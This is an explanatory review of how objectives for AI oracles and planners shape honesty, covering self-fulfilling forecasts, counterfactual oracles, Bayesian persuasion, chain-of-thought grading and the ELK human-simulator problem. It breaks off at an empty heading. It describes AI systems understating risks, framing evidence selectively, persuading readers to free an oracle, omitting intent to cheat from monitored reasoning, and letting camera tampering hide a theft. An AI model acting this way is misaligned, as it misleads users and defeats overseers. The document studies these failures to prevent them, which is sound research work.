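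With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and for small influences the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence. The researchers simulated random toy worlds with five outcomes and a quadratic score. Across the 948 runs that finished, the best report was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. Those worlds were simple and linear, so this figure is weak evidence about real forecasts. The impossibility result is more worrying for planning oracles, since a plan of any size has many more than two possible outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that proper rules can reward manipulation in a narrower two-outcome model. Chan added audits to the model and built a simple class of rules that avoids the problem there.

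Plans add a further difficulty because people only see the results of the plan they adopt. Suppose the town would stay dry with probability 70% if the levee were built, and would flood with probability 99% if it weren't. If the system reports these probabilities, the council builds the levee and the expected squared error is 0.21. If the system reports that the levee would be useless, the council doesn't build it and so never tests the false claim. The town almost certainly floods, as forecast, and the expected squared error is 0.0099.

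Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem under the name "decision markets". Othman and Sandholm, cited by Oesterheld and colleagues, showed in 2010 that an expert advising on a decision may gain by mispredicting. One remedy is to align the scoring rule with the decision-maker's goals, which requires someone to write those goals down. Chen and colleagues proposed that the decision-maker choose partly at random, so that every plan has some chance of being tested. This may suit a website choosing between two layouts, but few councils would be willing to choose at random whether to build a levee.

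### Ignoring the effect of the report

These results assume that the system considers the consequences of its words when choosing them. Some researchers therefore want to exclude those consequences from the objective. The system may still predict how people will react, but it gets no reward for choosing words that produce a convenient reaction.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a simple way to do this. The forecaster chooses its report as if the report would not change *f*(*p*), although it will. After publishing, it observes the new probabilities, moves its report to match them, and repeats. Under suitable conditions, the reports converge to a fixed point. They show that several ordinary learning methods have the same property, as does a prediction market in which each trader has little weight.

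Honesty of this kind can still be harmful. Their example is a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The formula they chose for *f* has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Honest reports of 10% and 90% are equally good by squared error, although a 90% chance of a run is much worse for depositors. With the repeated method, a forecaster that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. In the second case, the forecaster makes a run very likely because of where it started, even though nothing rewarded it for causing one. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) counts this among the basic problems with oracles, and notes that advice can become self-fulfilling even when the AI isn't aware of its situation.

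### Answers that nobody reads

A more direct solution is to reward the system only when nobody sees what it wrote. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

1. A person asks a question about something measurable, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle writes an answer.
2. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs. The answer goes to an automated system instead of a person. The automated system waits for the real result and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.
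3. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only after that.

The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*, where *S* is the score and *I* is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The oracle writes its answer before anyone knows whether it will be erased, so it can gain only by writing the answer that would score best if nobody read it. An unread answer doesn't affect what happens, which is the condition the proof of honesty needed. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed the worst case, an oracle so capable that some message would persuade its readers to set it free. Such a message earns nothing here, because the reward is zero whenever people read the answer. This depends on the oracle being unable to tamper with the automated scorer.

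The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to tell the patient that treatment is hopeless, but its answers predict what happens if nobody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was erased, the company made its underlying profit. Otherwise it made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict the unread case perfectly, so every company whose forecast was public made 30% more than forecast. For a company with an underlying profit of 6, the network would forecast 6 and the company would make 7.8. The only public forecast that would have been correct was 10.5.

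For warnings, people want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. A forecast that the dam will fail unless someone repairs it is most useful if someone then repairs it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that predictions of risk should be self-negating in this way. It also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in an imagined world that the system uses for planning. Users never lose an answer, but the design relies on that imagined world being accurate.

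A counterfactual oracle is harder to use for plans. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the question "will this medical treatment work" gets a useful answer only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. For the flood plan, that would mean building the levee without the council reading the explanation, which gives up the human decision that made a planning oracle attractive. This would be less of a problem for cheap plans that people can try many times. After an erasure, people also must not put the same question to a second oracle, or the first will be predicting a world in which they read the second one's answer.

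A more basic problem is that the design can score a forecast nobody read, but not an explanation nobody read. A machine can compare the forecast with what eventually happens, whereas an explanation is supposed to give a reader an accurate belief *b*, and without a reader there is no *b* to score. Two answers with the same forecast therefore get the same reward, even if one is clear and the other incomprehensible. A designer could show erased explanations to simulated readers, like the small models that Band and colleagues used, and score those readers' beliefs. This would reward clarity again without letting the explanation influence the outcome. It would also reward the false figures and well-chosen photographs again if they improved a simulated reader's belief, and the real user would see them too.

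Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers thought to be safe, such as yes or no. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where naming a possibility makes that possibility much more likely. Such a list can include the names of ten companies, but it is too short to include an explanation of a plan.

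### Cutting the path through the user's beliefs

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let people see and respond to what the system does but change how the reward counts the effects. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their example is a person's political beliefs. The designer picks a default action, estimates how the delicate part would develop under that action, and calculates the reward as if it had developed that way, so the system gets no reward for changing the delicate part in reality.

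They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path by a river. Taking the long way earns 1 point, and taking the short path earns 10 if the person is out of the way. An ordinary reward-maximising agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The modified agent calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent does take the short path, so it adapts to changes in the delicate part without having a reason to cause them.

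In the flood example, the result depends on where the designer cuts the path *e* → *b* → *c* → *w*. If the designer treats the council's belief *b* as delicate, the objective calculates the reward as if the council had kept its default belief. Every explanation then gets the same accuracy score, so the objective doesn't reward the system for informing anyone.

The other option is to cut the path after the belief, and score *b* against what would have happened if the council had read only a standard leaflet. The outcome is fixed again, so the proof from the fixed world applies. In the treatment example, suppose the chance of success after a standard leaflet is 50%. A report of 1% has an expected squared error of about 0.49, compared with 0.25 for a report of 50%, so the system scores better by telling the patient the truth. This removes the incentive for self-fulfilling explanations and still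 rewards clarity. But the system still picks its words for their effect on *b*, so it will still double the figure for a user who halves every risk. As with the counterfactual oracle, the user also learns what would have happened without the explanation, which may differ from what will happen now.

Such a reward is also difficult to calculate. Once the patient has read the report, nobody can observe what would have happened after the leaflet. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot in general identify effects that run along only some causal paths over several steps, although a simulator can. The designer also needs a causal diagram, a way to observe beliefs, and a moral judgement about what counts as delicate. If the system's own predictor simulates the default, the reward is only as accurate as that predictor.

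Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee a safe result either. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommendation service whose users grow fonder of whatever it shows them. Ordinary training pushed users towards more predictable tastes. The modified objectives slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The researchers call a delicate part "stable" if it is unlikely to come to harm when nobody is trying to influence it. Their approach is safe only when this condition holds. It may not hold for a frightened patient, who could give up treatment after an honest report of 20%.

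### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build the whole system around a predictor that has nothing to gain from its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced this design, called Scientist AI, whose training objective does not depend on interaction with the real world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

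Their Predictor learns from a fixed dataset to estimate the probability of a statement given other statements. The data distinguish facts from claims. A measurement goes in as a fact, but an article asserting X goes in as "this author wrote X", and the Predictor has to work out whether the author wrote it partly because X is true. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers, and nobody may use those outcomes to choose between versions of it. If the outcomes are later recorded, they can enter the data for a future training run as ordinary observations.

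The Predictor can still estimate what would happen if a particular forecast were published. For the bank, it could estimate a 10% risk of a run if 10% is published and a 90% risk if 90% is published. A separate program then chooses which forecast to publish, using explicit criteria that people can audit. Someone has to write down that a sound bank is better than a failed one, which seems preferable to leaving the choice to a scoring rule or a starting value. The program also queries the Predictor for the probability that an answer would cause specified harms, and withholds the answer if the added risk exceeds a threshold. This check should catch the fatal report in Viliam_Bur's example, provided that suicide is one of the specified harms.

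A component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on the question. The Predictor estimates how probable each one is, and the system combines these estimates into its final forecast. It can then show the user the statements as an explanation, much like a proof sketch. Training favours statements that make the forecast more accurate, and the reader's reaction doesn't affect training, so the system has no incentive to add a frightening photograph or double a figure to sway the reader.

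It also gives the system no reason to help the reader. If the council asks whether the levee will keep the town dry, the useful statements might concern the soil under the levee and the height of past floods. The effect on the farmland doesn't help predict whether the town floods, so the Explainer can leave it out. The council gets an accurate forecast and a sound argument for it, but doesn't learn about the farms unless someone asks or the guardrail's list of harms covers them. The objective also does nothing to keep the argument short enough for the council to follow.

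The safety argument for Scientist AI is still largely theoretical. Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, multiplied by how much training could increase that share. They argue that both factors are small but have not measured either. They say what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They do not want to start from an existing language model, so developers would lose that head start. They also accept that a model might know things it cannot put into words, which would be missing from its explanations. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system with independent checks, where it might forecast the consequences of a software patch proposed by another program.

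### Hiding the reasoning from the graders

Developers of current language models already use a limited version of this idea. Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before answering. During reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored attempts more likely, the graders are often other language models. If the graders read the working, training can favour working that looks good to them, and a model may learn to leave out anything that would lower its score. Hiding the working from the graders removes the direct reward for making it look good.

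OpenAI disclosed that graders had still accidentally seen the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assessed the company's evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI hopes to keep its models easy to monitor, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) observes that monitoring is easier if a model writes down its intention to cheat than if it omits it. The company says it tests for this during training and before deployment.

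Hiding the working from graders has drawbacks similar to those of the other methods. Training doesn't reward the model for making the working clear to a reader, so it may become terse or strange if that helps the model reach good answers. Pressure on the answer may also affect the working indirectly, since the same network writes both. For a planning oracle, the main limitation is that hiding the working protects only the working. Graders still see the explanation written for the user, because it is part of the answer.

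## Rewarding explanations that the user approves or acts on well

Another family of objectives scores an explanation by what the user does with it. The town council reads about the levee because it has to vote, so accurate beliefs are of little use to it unless they help it vote well. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, complain that researchers usually judge explanations by properties only weakly tied to their purpose. They propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves performance on a specified decision. They also distinguish what an ideal reader could achieve with an explanation from how much it actually improves people's decisions, since it may contain the right information in a form that people can't use.

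Judging explanations by how well the user acts on them would fix the problem with the footpath. Ten routine answers earned 10 bits under the accuracy score, but they have no value for the decision if none of them would change a vote. The paragraph about the farmland is very useful if it leads the council to a better plan.

Often nobody knows which decision the user faces. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) suggests substituting a game about the fact being explained. The listener sees different ways the world might have been, sampled in proportion to their probability, and has to choose a change that would alter the fact. A good explanation of why the town will stay dry would help the council identify what that depends on. It wouldn't have to mention the farms, because the game is about the town.

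Approval is much easier to collect. A user can click a button to say that an explanation helped, and nobody has to define helpfulness first. According to *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024), most developers optimise their models directly for human preferences instead of formalising helpfulness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings.

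### What the click measures

A click might record that the user approves of the explanation, that they feel they have understood the plan, or that they went on to make a good decision. One can occur without the others, though people often treat all three as one objective. A councillor may approve of a text because it is polite and supports what they already wanted. They may feel that they understand the levee because the text is fluent and has a clear diagram, yet be unable to say when the levee would fail. Another councillor may find the explanation tedious and still vote correctly because of a figure on its second page.

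Research on summaries provides some evidence that text that reads well does not always help people decide well. *Decision-Focused Summarization* (2021) describes a method that selects text by how well it supports a decision. Its summaries scored worse than those from other methods on automatic measures of coherence and grammar, but people who read them made better decisions. This is only indirect evidence about how well readers feel they have understood, because automatic measures of coherence are only a rough guide to that feeling.

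A system that maximises a feeling in the user can do so without informing them. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky considered rewarding an advisory system for how happy the user is, and expected it to convince the user to take drugs. Rewarding the feeling of having understood is less extreme, but a system can produce that feeling by leaving out whatever makes the plan confusing.

Decision quality is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires working out what the user should have chosen, which may take decades for the levee. Users can give approval the same day, and in a planning oracle they may approve both the explanation and the plan with a single click. The next example therefore uses the simplest approval objective, which rewards the system whenever the user accepts.

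### Twice as many acceptances

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that even a perfectly rational user is not safe from such a system. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to be right, but the same numbers can be used for an example about plans.

Suppose that 30% of a system's plans are safe, and that the user accepts a plan if they think it at least 50% likely to be safe. With no explanation, the user rejects everything. If the system reveals which plans are safe, the user accepts 30% of them. The system can do better by reporting "passes" for every safe plan and for 3 in 7 of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 plans, this gives:

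| | "Passes" | "Fails" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plans | 30 | 0 |
| Unsafe plans | 30 | 40 |

The user knows this reporting rule, so when they see "passes", they work out that half of such plans are safe. That is just enough for them to accept, so the system gets 60 plans accepted instead of 30. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a user who is exactly undecided accepts, but the system could also avoid the tie by passing slightly fewer unsafe plans.

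The fraction 3/7 comes from Bayes' rule. If the system passes a share *x* of the unsafe plans, then

*P*(safe | "passes") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*)

and this is at least 0.5 as long as *x* is no more than 3/7. No other rule gets more plans accepted. A rational user's beliefs have to average out to the 30% they started with, and every acceptance requires a belief of at least 50%, so the user can accept at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the plans.

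The reports do not increase the number of correct decisions. If the user rejects every plan without reading anything, they make the right choice for the 70 unsafe ones. If they follow the reports, they correctly accept 30 plans and correctly reject 40, which is also 70 correct decisions. The reports are therefore worth zero by Guo and colleagues' measure. They do make the user's beliefs more accurate, raising the expected logarithmic score from −0.88 to −0.60 bits, but all of that improvement comes from greater certainty about plans the user would have rejected anyway.

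A system can follow such a rule without saying anything false. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must report the full outcome of the investigation, but chooses whom to question and which forensic tests to run. A planning oracle could similarly choose to simulate the levee only in moderate floods. It could then truthfully report "The levee held in every simulated flood" for all the good levees and some of the bad ones. If the system also knows which levees would fail in a severe flood, its explanation is selective framing, even though the user correctly concludes 50% from what they have read.

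The example relies on the system committing to its reporting rule in advance. If it could change the rule after seeing that a plan is unsafe, it would report "passes" every time, and the report would carry no information. A human advocate may find this commitment hard to make. A trained model comes closer to making it, because training shapes how it reports on thousands of plans before it sees this one, and users can learn its habits from its record.

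The system can get fewer plans accepted when the stakes are higher. If accepting an unsafe plan is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, a rational user accepts a plan only when at least 90% confident that it is safe, and the system can get at most a third of its plans accepted. The incentive also changes if the user would accept plans without an explanation. If 60% of plans were safe, a user with the original 50% threshold would accept them all by default. Information could then only lower the acceptance rate, so a system rewarded for acceptance would do best to give no explanation.

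Wanting acceptance can affect the plan as well as its explanation. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about the value of every project but gives no weight to the value of rejecting them all. When that value is moderate, the adviser leans towards projects that look better to the decision-maker, even where both would be better off with a different one. A system in this position might predict that restoring a wetland would protect the town best, but propose the levee because it expects the council to doubt the wetland plan.

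### When a false statement scores higher

A system that earned its reward from good decisions would gain nothing from the pass-or-fail rule, because the rule leaves the user's decisions no better. Its incentives are different, and cognitive scientists have worked them out with some precision. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, split a speaker's aims in two. Epistemic utility concerns what the listener believes, and decision-theoretic utility concerns what the listener does. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, a statement *u* gets these scores:

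- truthfulness: +1 if *u* is true, and −1 if it is false
- relevance: Σ *P*(*c* | *u*) · *R*(*c*, *w*), summed over the choices *c* on offer, where *R* is how good a choice really is
- combined: λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × truthfulness

The speaker's objective combines truthfulness, which doesn't depend on the listener's options, with relevance, which doesn't depend on whether *u* is true. The weight λ on relevance is 0 for a speaker who cares only about truth and 1 for one who cares only about the listener's choice.

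Their experiments use mushrooms. Green ones are worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2, and a spotted pattern adds 1, a plain one 0 and a striped one −1. A guide knows these values and may tell a tourist the value of one feature. Suppose the tourist has to choose between a red spotted mushroom (1 point), a red plain one (0) and a blue striped one (−3). The tourist believes the guide, expects 0 from any feature the guide doesn't mention, and usually but not always picks the mushroom that seems best. With a typical setting for how reliably the tourist chooses, the scores are:

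| The guide's statement | Truthfulness | Chance of picking the best mushroom | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green is worth 2 | +1 | 33% | −0.67 |
| Spots are worth 1 | +1 | 91% | 0.77 |
| Spots are worth 2 | −1 | over 99% | 0.99 |

The statement about green is true but useless, because none of the mushrooms is green. The false exaggeration about spots gets the best result because it makes a slightly unreliable tourist choose more decisively, so a guide whose only goal is the tourist's score will exaggerate.

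In this example, the truth still scores higher unless λ is above about 0.9. People's λ seems to be lower than that when nobody steers them. Sumers and colleagues found that their participants traded truth against relevance by degrees and did not put either first. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a reconstruction of the model in code, lists the fitted λ for unsteered participants as 0.55 when they chose their own statements and 0.75 when they decided whether to endorse a given one. But the penalty for a falsehood stays the same however high the stakes are. At a λ of 0.55, any falsehood that improves the expected result by more than about 1.6 points scores higher than an otherwise equal truth, and far more can be at stake in a flood than in choosing mushrooms.

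The damage often appears in the listener's next decision. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) simulated one speaker who aimed only to give the listener accurate beliefs and another who maximised the listener's expected points in a choice between three objects. The second speaker told the truth only 36% of the time but earned the listener 1.28 points on average, compared with 0.54 for the accurate speaker. When the second speaker's listeners applied their new beliefs to other sets of objects, they earned 0.52 points, slightly less than listeners who had heard only the truth.

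Widening the decision helped a great deal. When the speaker had to prepare the listener for a choice among all nine objects in the game, it told the truth 53% of the time, and listeners' earnings across other choices rose to 0.95. A speaker that maximised perfectly told the truth every time. Widening the decision did not help a speaker that aimed only to get the single best object chosen, which still told the truth only half the time. These were simulations with a listener who hears one sentence and believes it, but the logic seems general. A false belief that improves one choice will probably spoil another, so a decision objective comes closer to honesty as the user relies on the same beliefs for more decisions. The council may use its beliefs about the river again when it approves new houses, but that later use doesn't affect the system's reward if the reward depends only on the levee vote.

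Language models have shown a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues gave seven models the guide's job. Most of them told more falsehoods when they reasoned in writing before answering, and a much larger share of the falsehoods were helpful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo stayed truthful throughout. All seven models are now old, and training on human feedback had made two of the others more truthful and more helpful. The result at least fits the theory, in which a speaker finds a useful falsehood by thinking about what the listener will do.

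### Who decides what a good decision is

Yudkowsky objected that rewarding a planning oracle for good outcomes would reward it for useful falsehoods. The definition of a good outcome matters as much as the falsehood. Suppose the levee is worth 4 points to the town, building it carries a 30% risk of flooding the farmland, and the objective counts flooded farmland as a loss of 10. The expected loss is 3, which is less than the gain of 4, so the council should build by the objective's standard.

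If the council also counts the loss as 10, it builds whether the report is honest or says 5%. Both reports earn the same reward, because the objective distinguishes only between beliefs that lead to different votes. An honest report earns the maximum reward here, but so do many dishonest ones.

Suppose the council counts flooded farmland as a loss of 20. If the system reports the risk honestly, the council expects a loss of 6 and votes no. If the system reports any risk under 20%, the council votes yes. The objective gives a yes 4 − 3 = 1 point and a no 0 points, so the system will understate the risk. By the council's own values, the levee leaves it 2 points worse off.

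The decision objective could use the council's values. This would make an honest report optimal if the council is rational, but someone would have to find out what those values are. Ballyk, who studies paternalistic advice in the laboratory, points out that advisers are often uncertain about both the preferences and the information of the people they advise. The designers could ask the council years later whether it was glad of its vote, but this would penalize good decisions that had unlucky outcomes, and a council that never heard about the farms would not regret its vote.

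The objective also undermines the reason for involving a person, which is to have someone who can refuse bad plans. If the objective already contains the right answer, and the system chooses its words to get the person to give that answer, the person's decision adds no check. Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried to describe precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and hadn't made much progress.

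Some people will still think it right to withhold information for the sake of a better result, but one experiment on one kind of problem suggests that the benefits are less dependable than theory implies. Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the ‘Greater Good’*, designed a policy that gave people recommendations and only part of the information in order to maximise the group's welfare. The policy was theoretically robust to several common departures from rational behaviour, but in an online experiment with 2,600 people it did no better than telling everyone everything.

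### When the user treats silence as bad news

Economists have a more hopeful result about withholding, even for a speaker who wants only acceptance. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may state any range, as long as it includes the true number.

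Suppose the label reads "at least six apples". If the box held seven, the seller could have written "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller of a full box will therefore label it. The seller of a box with 99 apples then has to label it too, or buyers will assume it holds fewer. Disclosure "unravels" in this way down to the last apple, until the seller has revealed everything. Milgrom (1979), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about salesmen, whose customers assume that any missing information is unfavourable.

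By this argument, an approval objective might be harmless for a planning oracle. If the system left out the chance of the levee failing, the council would assume the worst, so the system's best way to win acceptance would be to give the real figure. Honesty would not have to be built into the objective, provided that the system could not make false statements and the council knew to treat an omission as a bad sign.

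Even then, the system would only be forced to share what it knows. Kamenica (2019) describes a later model in which a sender publicly chooses how much to find out, then discloses whatever it likes in verifiable form. This model has the same outcomes as the original persuasion model, so a system that can choose which floods to simulate could disclose every result and still get 60% of its plans accepted.

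Grossman says the result also requires that buyers can check the seller's statements afterwards with almost no effort or expense. They can check a diamond's weight this way, but not a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers. A forecast of 90% for one levee is closer to the doctor's claim, since the levee will either hold or fail, and neither outcome shows that the forecast was wrong. Communication must also take little effort or expense. Grossman says that a doctor who wanted to explain their contribution to the study of ulcers might first have to put the patient through four years of medical school. An advanced planner would have the same difficulty explaining its plan to a council.

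Where quality is hard to describe or check, Grossman suggests warranties as a substitute. A carmaker that can't prove its cars are well built can promise to pay if they break down, and buyers will be suspicious of a carmaker that offers less than full cover. A developer could similarly promise to compensate the town if the levee fails. But Grossman's proof requires that the chance of a breakdown depend only on the product's quality, and a levee may fail because the town didn't maintain it. The promise would also have to name the farmers to protect them.

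Buyers must also be rational, which is less of a problem than it sounds. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) found that when advisers had something to gain, people's inferences from their advice closely followed a rational model. People have more trouble allowing for information they don't know about than for a motive they know about.

### Facts the user does not know are missing

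*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that even where fraud laws stop sellers from lying, buyers sometimes get unpleasant surprises and inferior products sometimes sell for too much. One possible reason, it suggests, is that buyers don't always know when a seller is withholding something.

The effect is large. Suppose the council thinks there is a 10% chance that the levee will harm the farmland, and that the system would mention the farmland if it had checked and found no harm. If the explanation doesn't mention the farmland and the council is certain that the system checked, it concludes that the levee will harm the farmland. If the council is 50% sure that the system checked, its estimate rises from 10% to 18%. The council would have to be about 89% sure that the system checked for its estimate to reach 50%.

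The council also has to know what the system is rewarded for. As with the footpath paragraph, a council that expects the system to mention every serious harm will be reassured when it doesn't mention the farms. If the system is instead rewarded for acceptance, the council is wrong to be reassured.

All of this assumes that the council has thought of the farmland. Grossman's buyers don't know how many apples are in the box, but they know that it holds apples and that more is better, so they can list every possibility and find the worst one. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a forum post applying Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to persuasive AI, an economist expects that listing the possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases. It is especially hard for a user who consults a planner because it knows more than they do. If nobody on the council suspects that a levee can push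 water onto farms downstream, they won't notice that the explanation leaves this out, and their estimate of the harm won't change.

A standard form for every plan would help with harms that people can name in advance. If the form had a line for damage to people outside the town, leaving it blank would count against the plan, and the unravelling argument would apply to that line. A system seeking approval would then have a reason to complete the form, but no reason to suggest missing lines.

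## The human simulator: answers that match what people would believe

Most of the objectives so far grade something about the user, such as what they believe, whether they approve or how well they choose. Another option is to train the system to report its own forecast *q*, whatever effect that has on the user. If the planner that proposed the levee predicted a flood on the farmland, that prediction is already somewhere in its calculations, and the council only needs a way to get it out. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study how to extract latent knowledge, which is information that a model uses to make its predictions but does not state. They explain why the obvious way of training a model to reveal this information may instead teach it to say what people would believe.

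### A diamond behind a camera

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a large number of sensors and moving parts. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the machinery, so an AI does it. The AI works as follows:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out.
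2. People watch predicted videos and judge how good they look. A second model learns to predict those judgements.
3. A search program tries many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted video should get the best judgement.

The SmartVault then carries out the plan itself, whereas a planning oracle would leave that to people. The same difficulty arises in both cases when people cannot understand a plan and so judge it by its predicted results.

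The owner can understand some of the vault's plans, like closing a door, but others have so many steps that the owner can only look at the predicted video. Such a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) imagines a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The owner sees a safe diamond and gives the vault a good rating, so training teaches the vault to let thieves do this.

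The owner could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a capable enough planner might find a way around any set of sensors, and the owner would be in an arms race with their own security system. Sending a person to check on the diamond could also fail, because in the worst case a plan could incapacitate the inspector and forge their report.

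The town council could face the same problem without any thief. Suppose it monitors the farmland with a water gauge, and one version of the levee plan changes the current so that silt blocks the gauge's inlet. The fields flood, but the gauge still reads low. A planner that looks for plans with low predicted readings would rate this version highly.

### Asking the predictor what happened

A working camera would show an empty pedestal after the theft, so a model that correctly predicts a video of a diamond must represent, in some form, the tampering that makes the camera wrong. The owner may have no idea how the plan corrupts the camera, but they would understand an honest "no" to the question "Does the video show what is really in the room?" and could then reject the plan.

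To make this possible, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. Training the predictor on camera footage lets it learn things that nobody could have taught it by answering questions, because later footage shows whether each prediction was right. As *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* explains, the hope is that the reporter can look up answers in the predictor even when people don't know them. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge".)

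The reporter still needs examples of correct answers, and the baseline strategy gets them from easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can tell what happened from the video and the list of actions. It may sometimes tamper with the camera, but clumsily enough for anyone to notice. People write down answers they are sure of, and developers train the reporter to give the same answers. The developers then ask it about plans that nobody can follow, and hope that it still answers honestly. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening and the reporter only has to put it into words.

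### Two reporters that pass the same test

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people who label its videos both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where each arrow points from one variable to another that depends on it. Once some of the values are known, inference gives probabilities for the rest. Real neural networks are much messier, but the researchers want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so a failure in a simple case is enough to reject the method.

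The predictor's net takes the first part of the video and the vault's actions as known values. From these, the predictor infers probabilities for its hidden variables, which could be anything from the voltage on a wire to the position of the diamond, and uses them to predict the second part of the video. The person who labels the video has a different net. They see both parts of the video and the actions, infer probabilities for their own variables, such as "the diamond is in the vault", and use those to answer the question.

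The owner wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which works out the value of each human variable from the predictor's variables. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks which of the owner's descriptions fits.

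The other possibility is a human simulator. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then works out what a person would conclude from them. If *z* stands for the predictor's variables, *v* for the whole video, *a* for the actions and *h* for the human variables, the two reporters answer a question *Q* like this:

- direct translator: Answer(*Q*, *T*(*z*)), where *T* translates the predictor's variables into human ones
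- human simulator: Answer(*Q*, *P*ₕ(*h* | *v*, *a*)), where *P*ₕ is the result of human inference

The tampering affects *z*, so it can change the direct translator's answer. It can change the human simulator's answer only if it leaves a trace in *v* or *a* that a person would recognise. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds with identical videos, one where the diamond is still on its pedestal and one where it is gone. When asked whether the diamond is there, the human simulator outputs "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator outputs "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

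Christiano and colleagues also give a version in which every quantity is exactly defined. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. The predictor models every cell, but the people in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid. They explain these counts in terms of objects, one of which has size 4 and stays still. Suppose this object is really a square of four live cells. Four live cells around an empty centre also stay still and produce the same count. The direct translator can tell the two patterns apart because it looks for the square, but the human simulator can't because it starts from the counts.

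### Where the idea came from

Christiano had described the same two possibilities earlier in 2021. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, the "intended policy" answers honestly and the "instrumental policy" predicts what a person would say. A slightly earlier post of his has a section called *A problem and three ideas*, and a summary in the post's comments describes one of his worries. A system that already makes predictions about people has a good model of them, and reusing that model to answer questions may be simpler than learning to translate everything else the system knows.

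He made the comparison more formal in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, which gives the person and the AI separate models of the world. There, an idealised person answers a question by Bayesian inference from what they observe, the calculation that the human simulator copies. One of the people who worked on the idea with him spent a week on a Game of Life version and published the unfinished result as *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*. It now carries a note that the longer report makes it obsolete.

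In that report, Christiano and colleagues no longer assume that the reporter borrows the predictor's model of people, because the reporter could learn to imitate people by itself. They expect this kind of imitation to be the harder problem, because a method that prevents borrowing would not prevent it.

### Counting the errors

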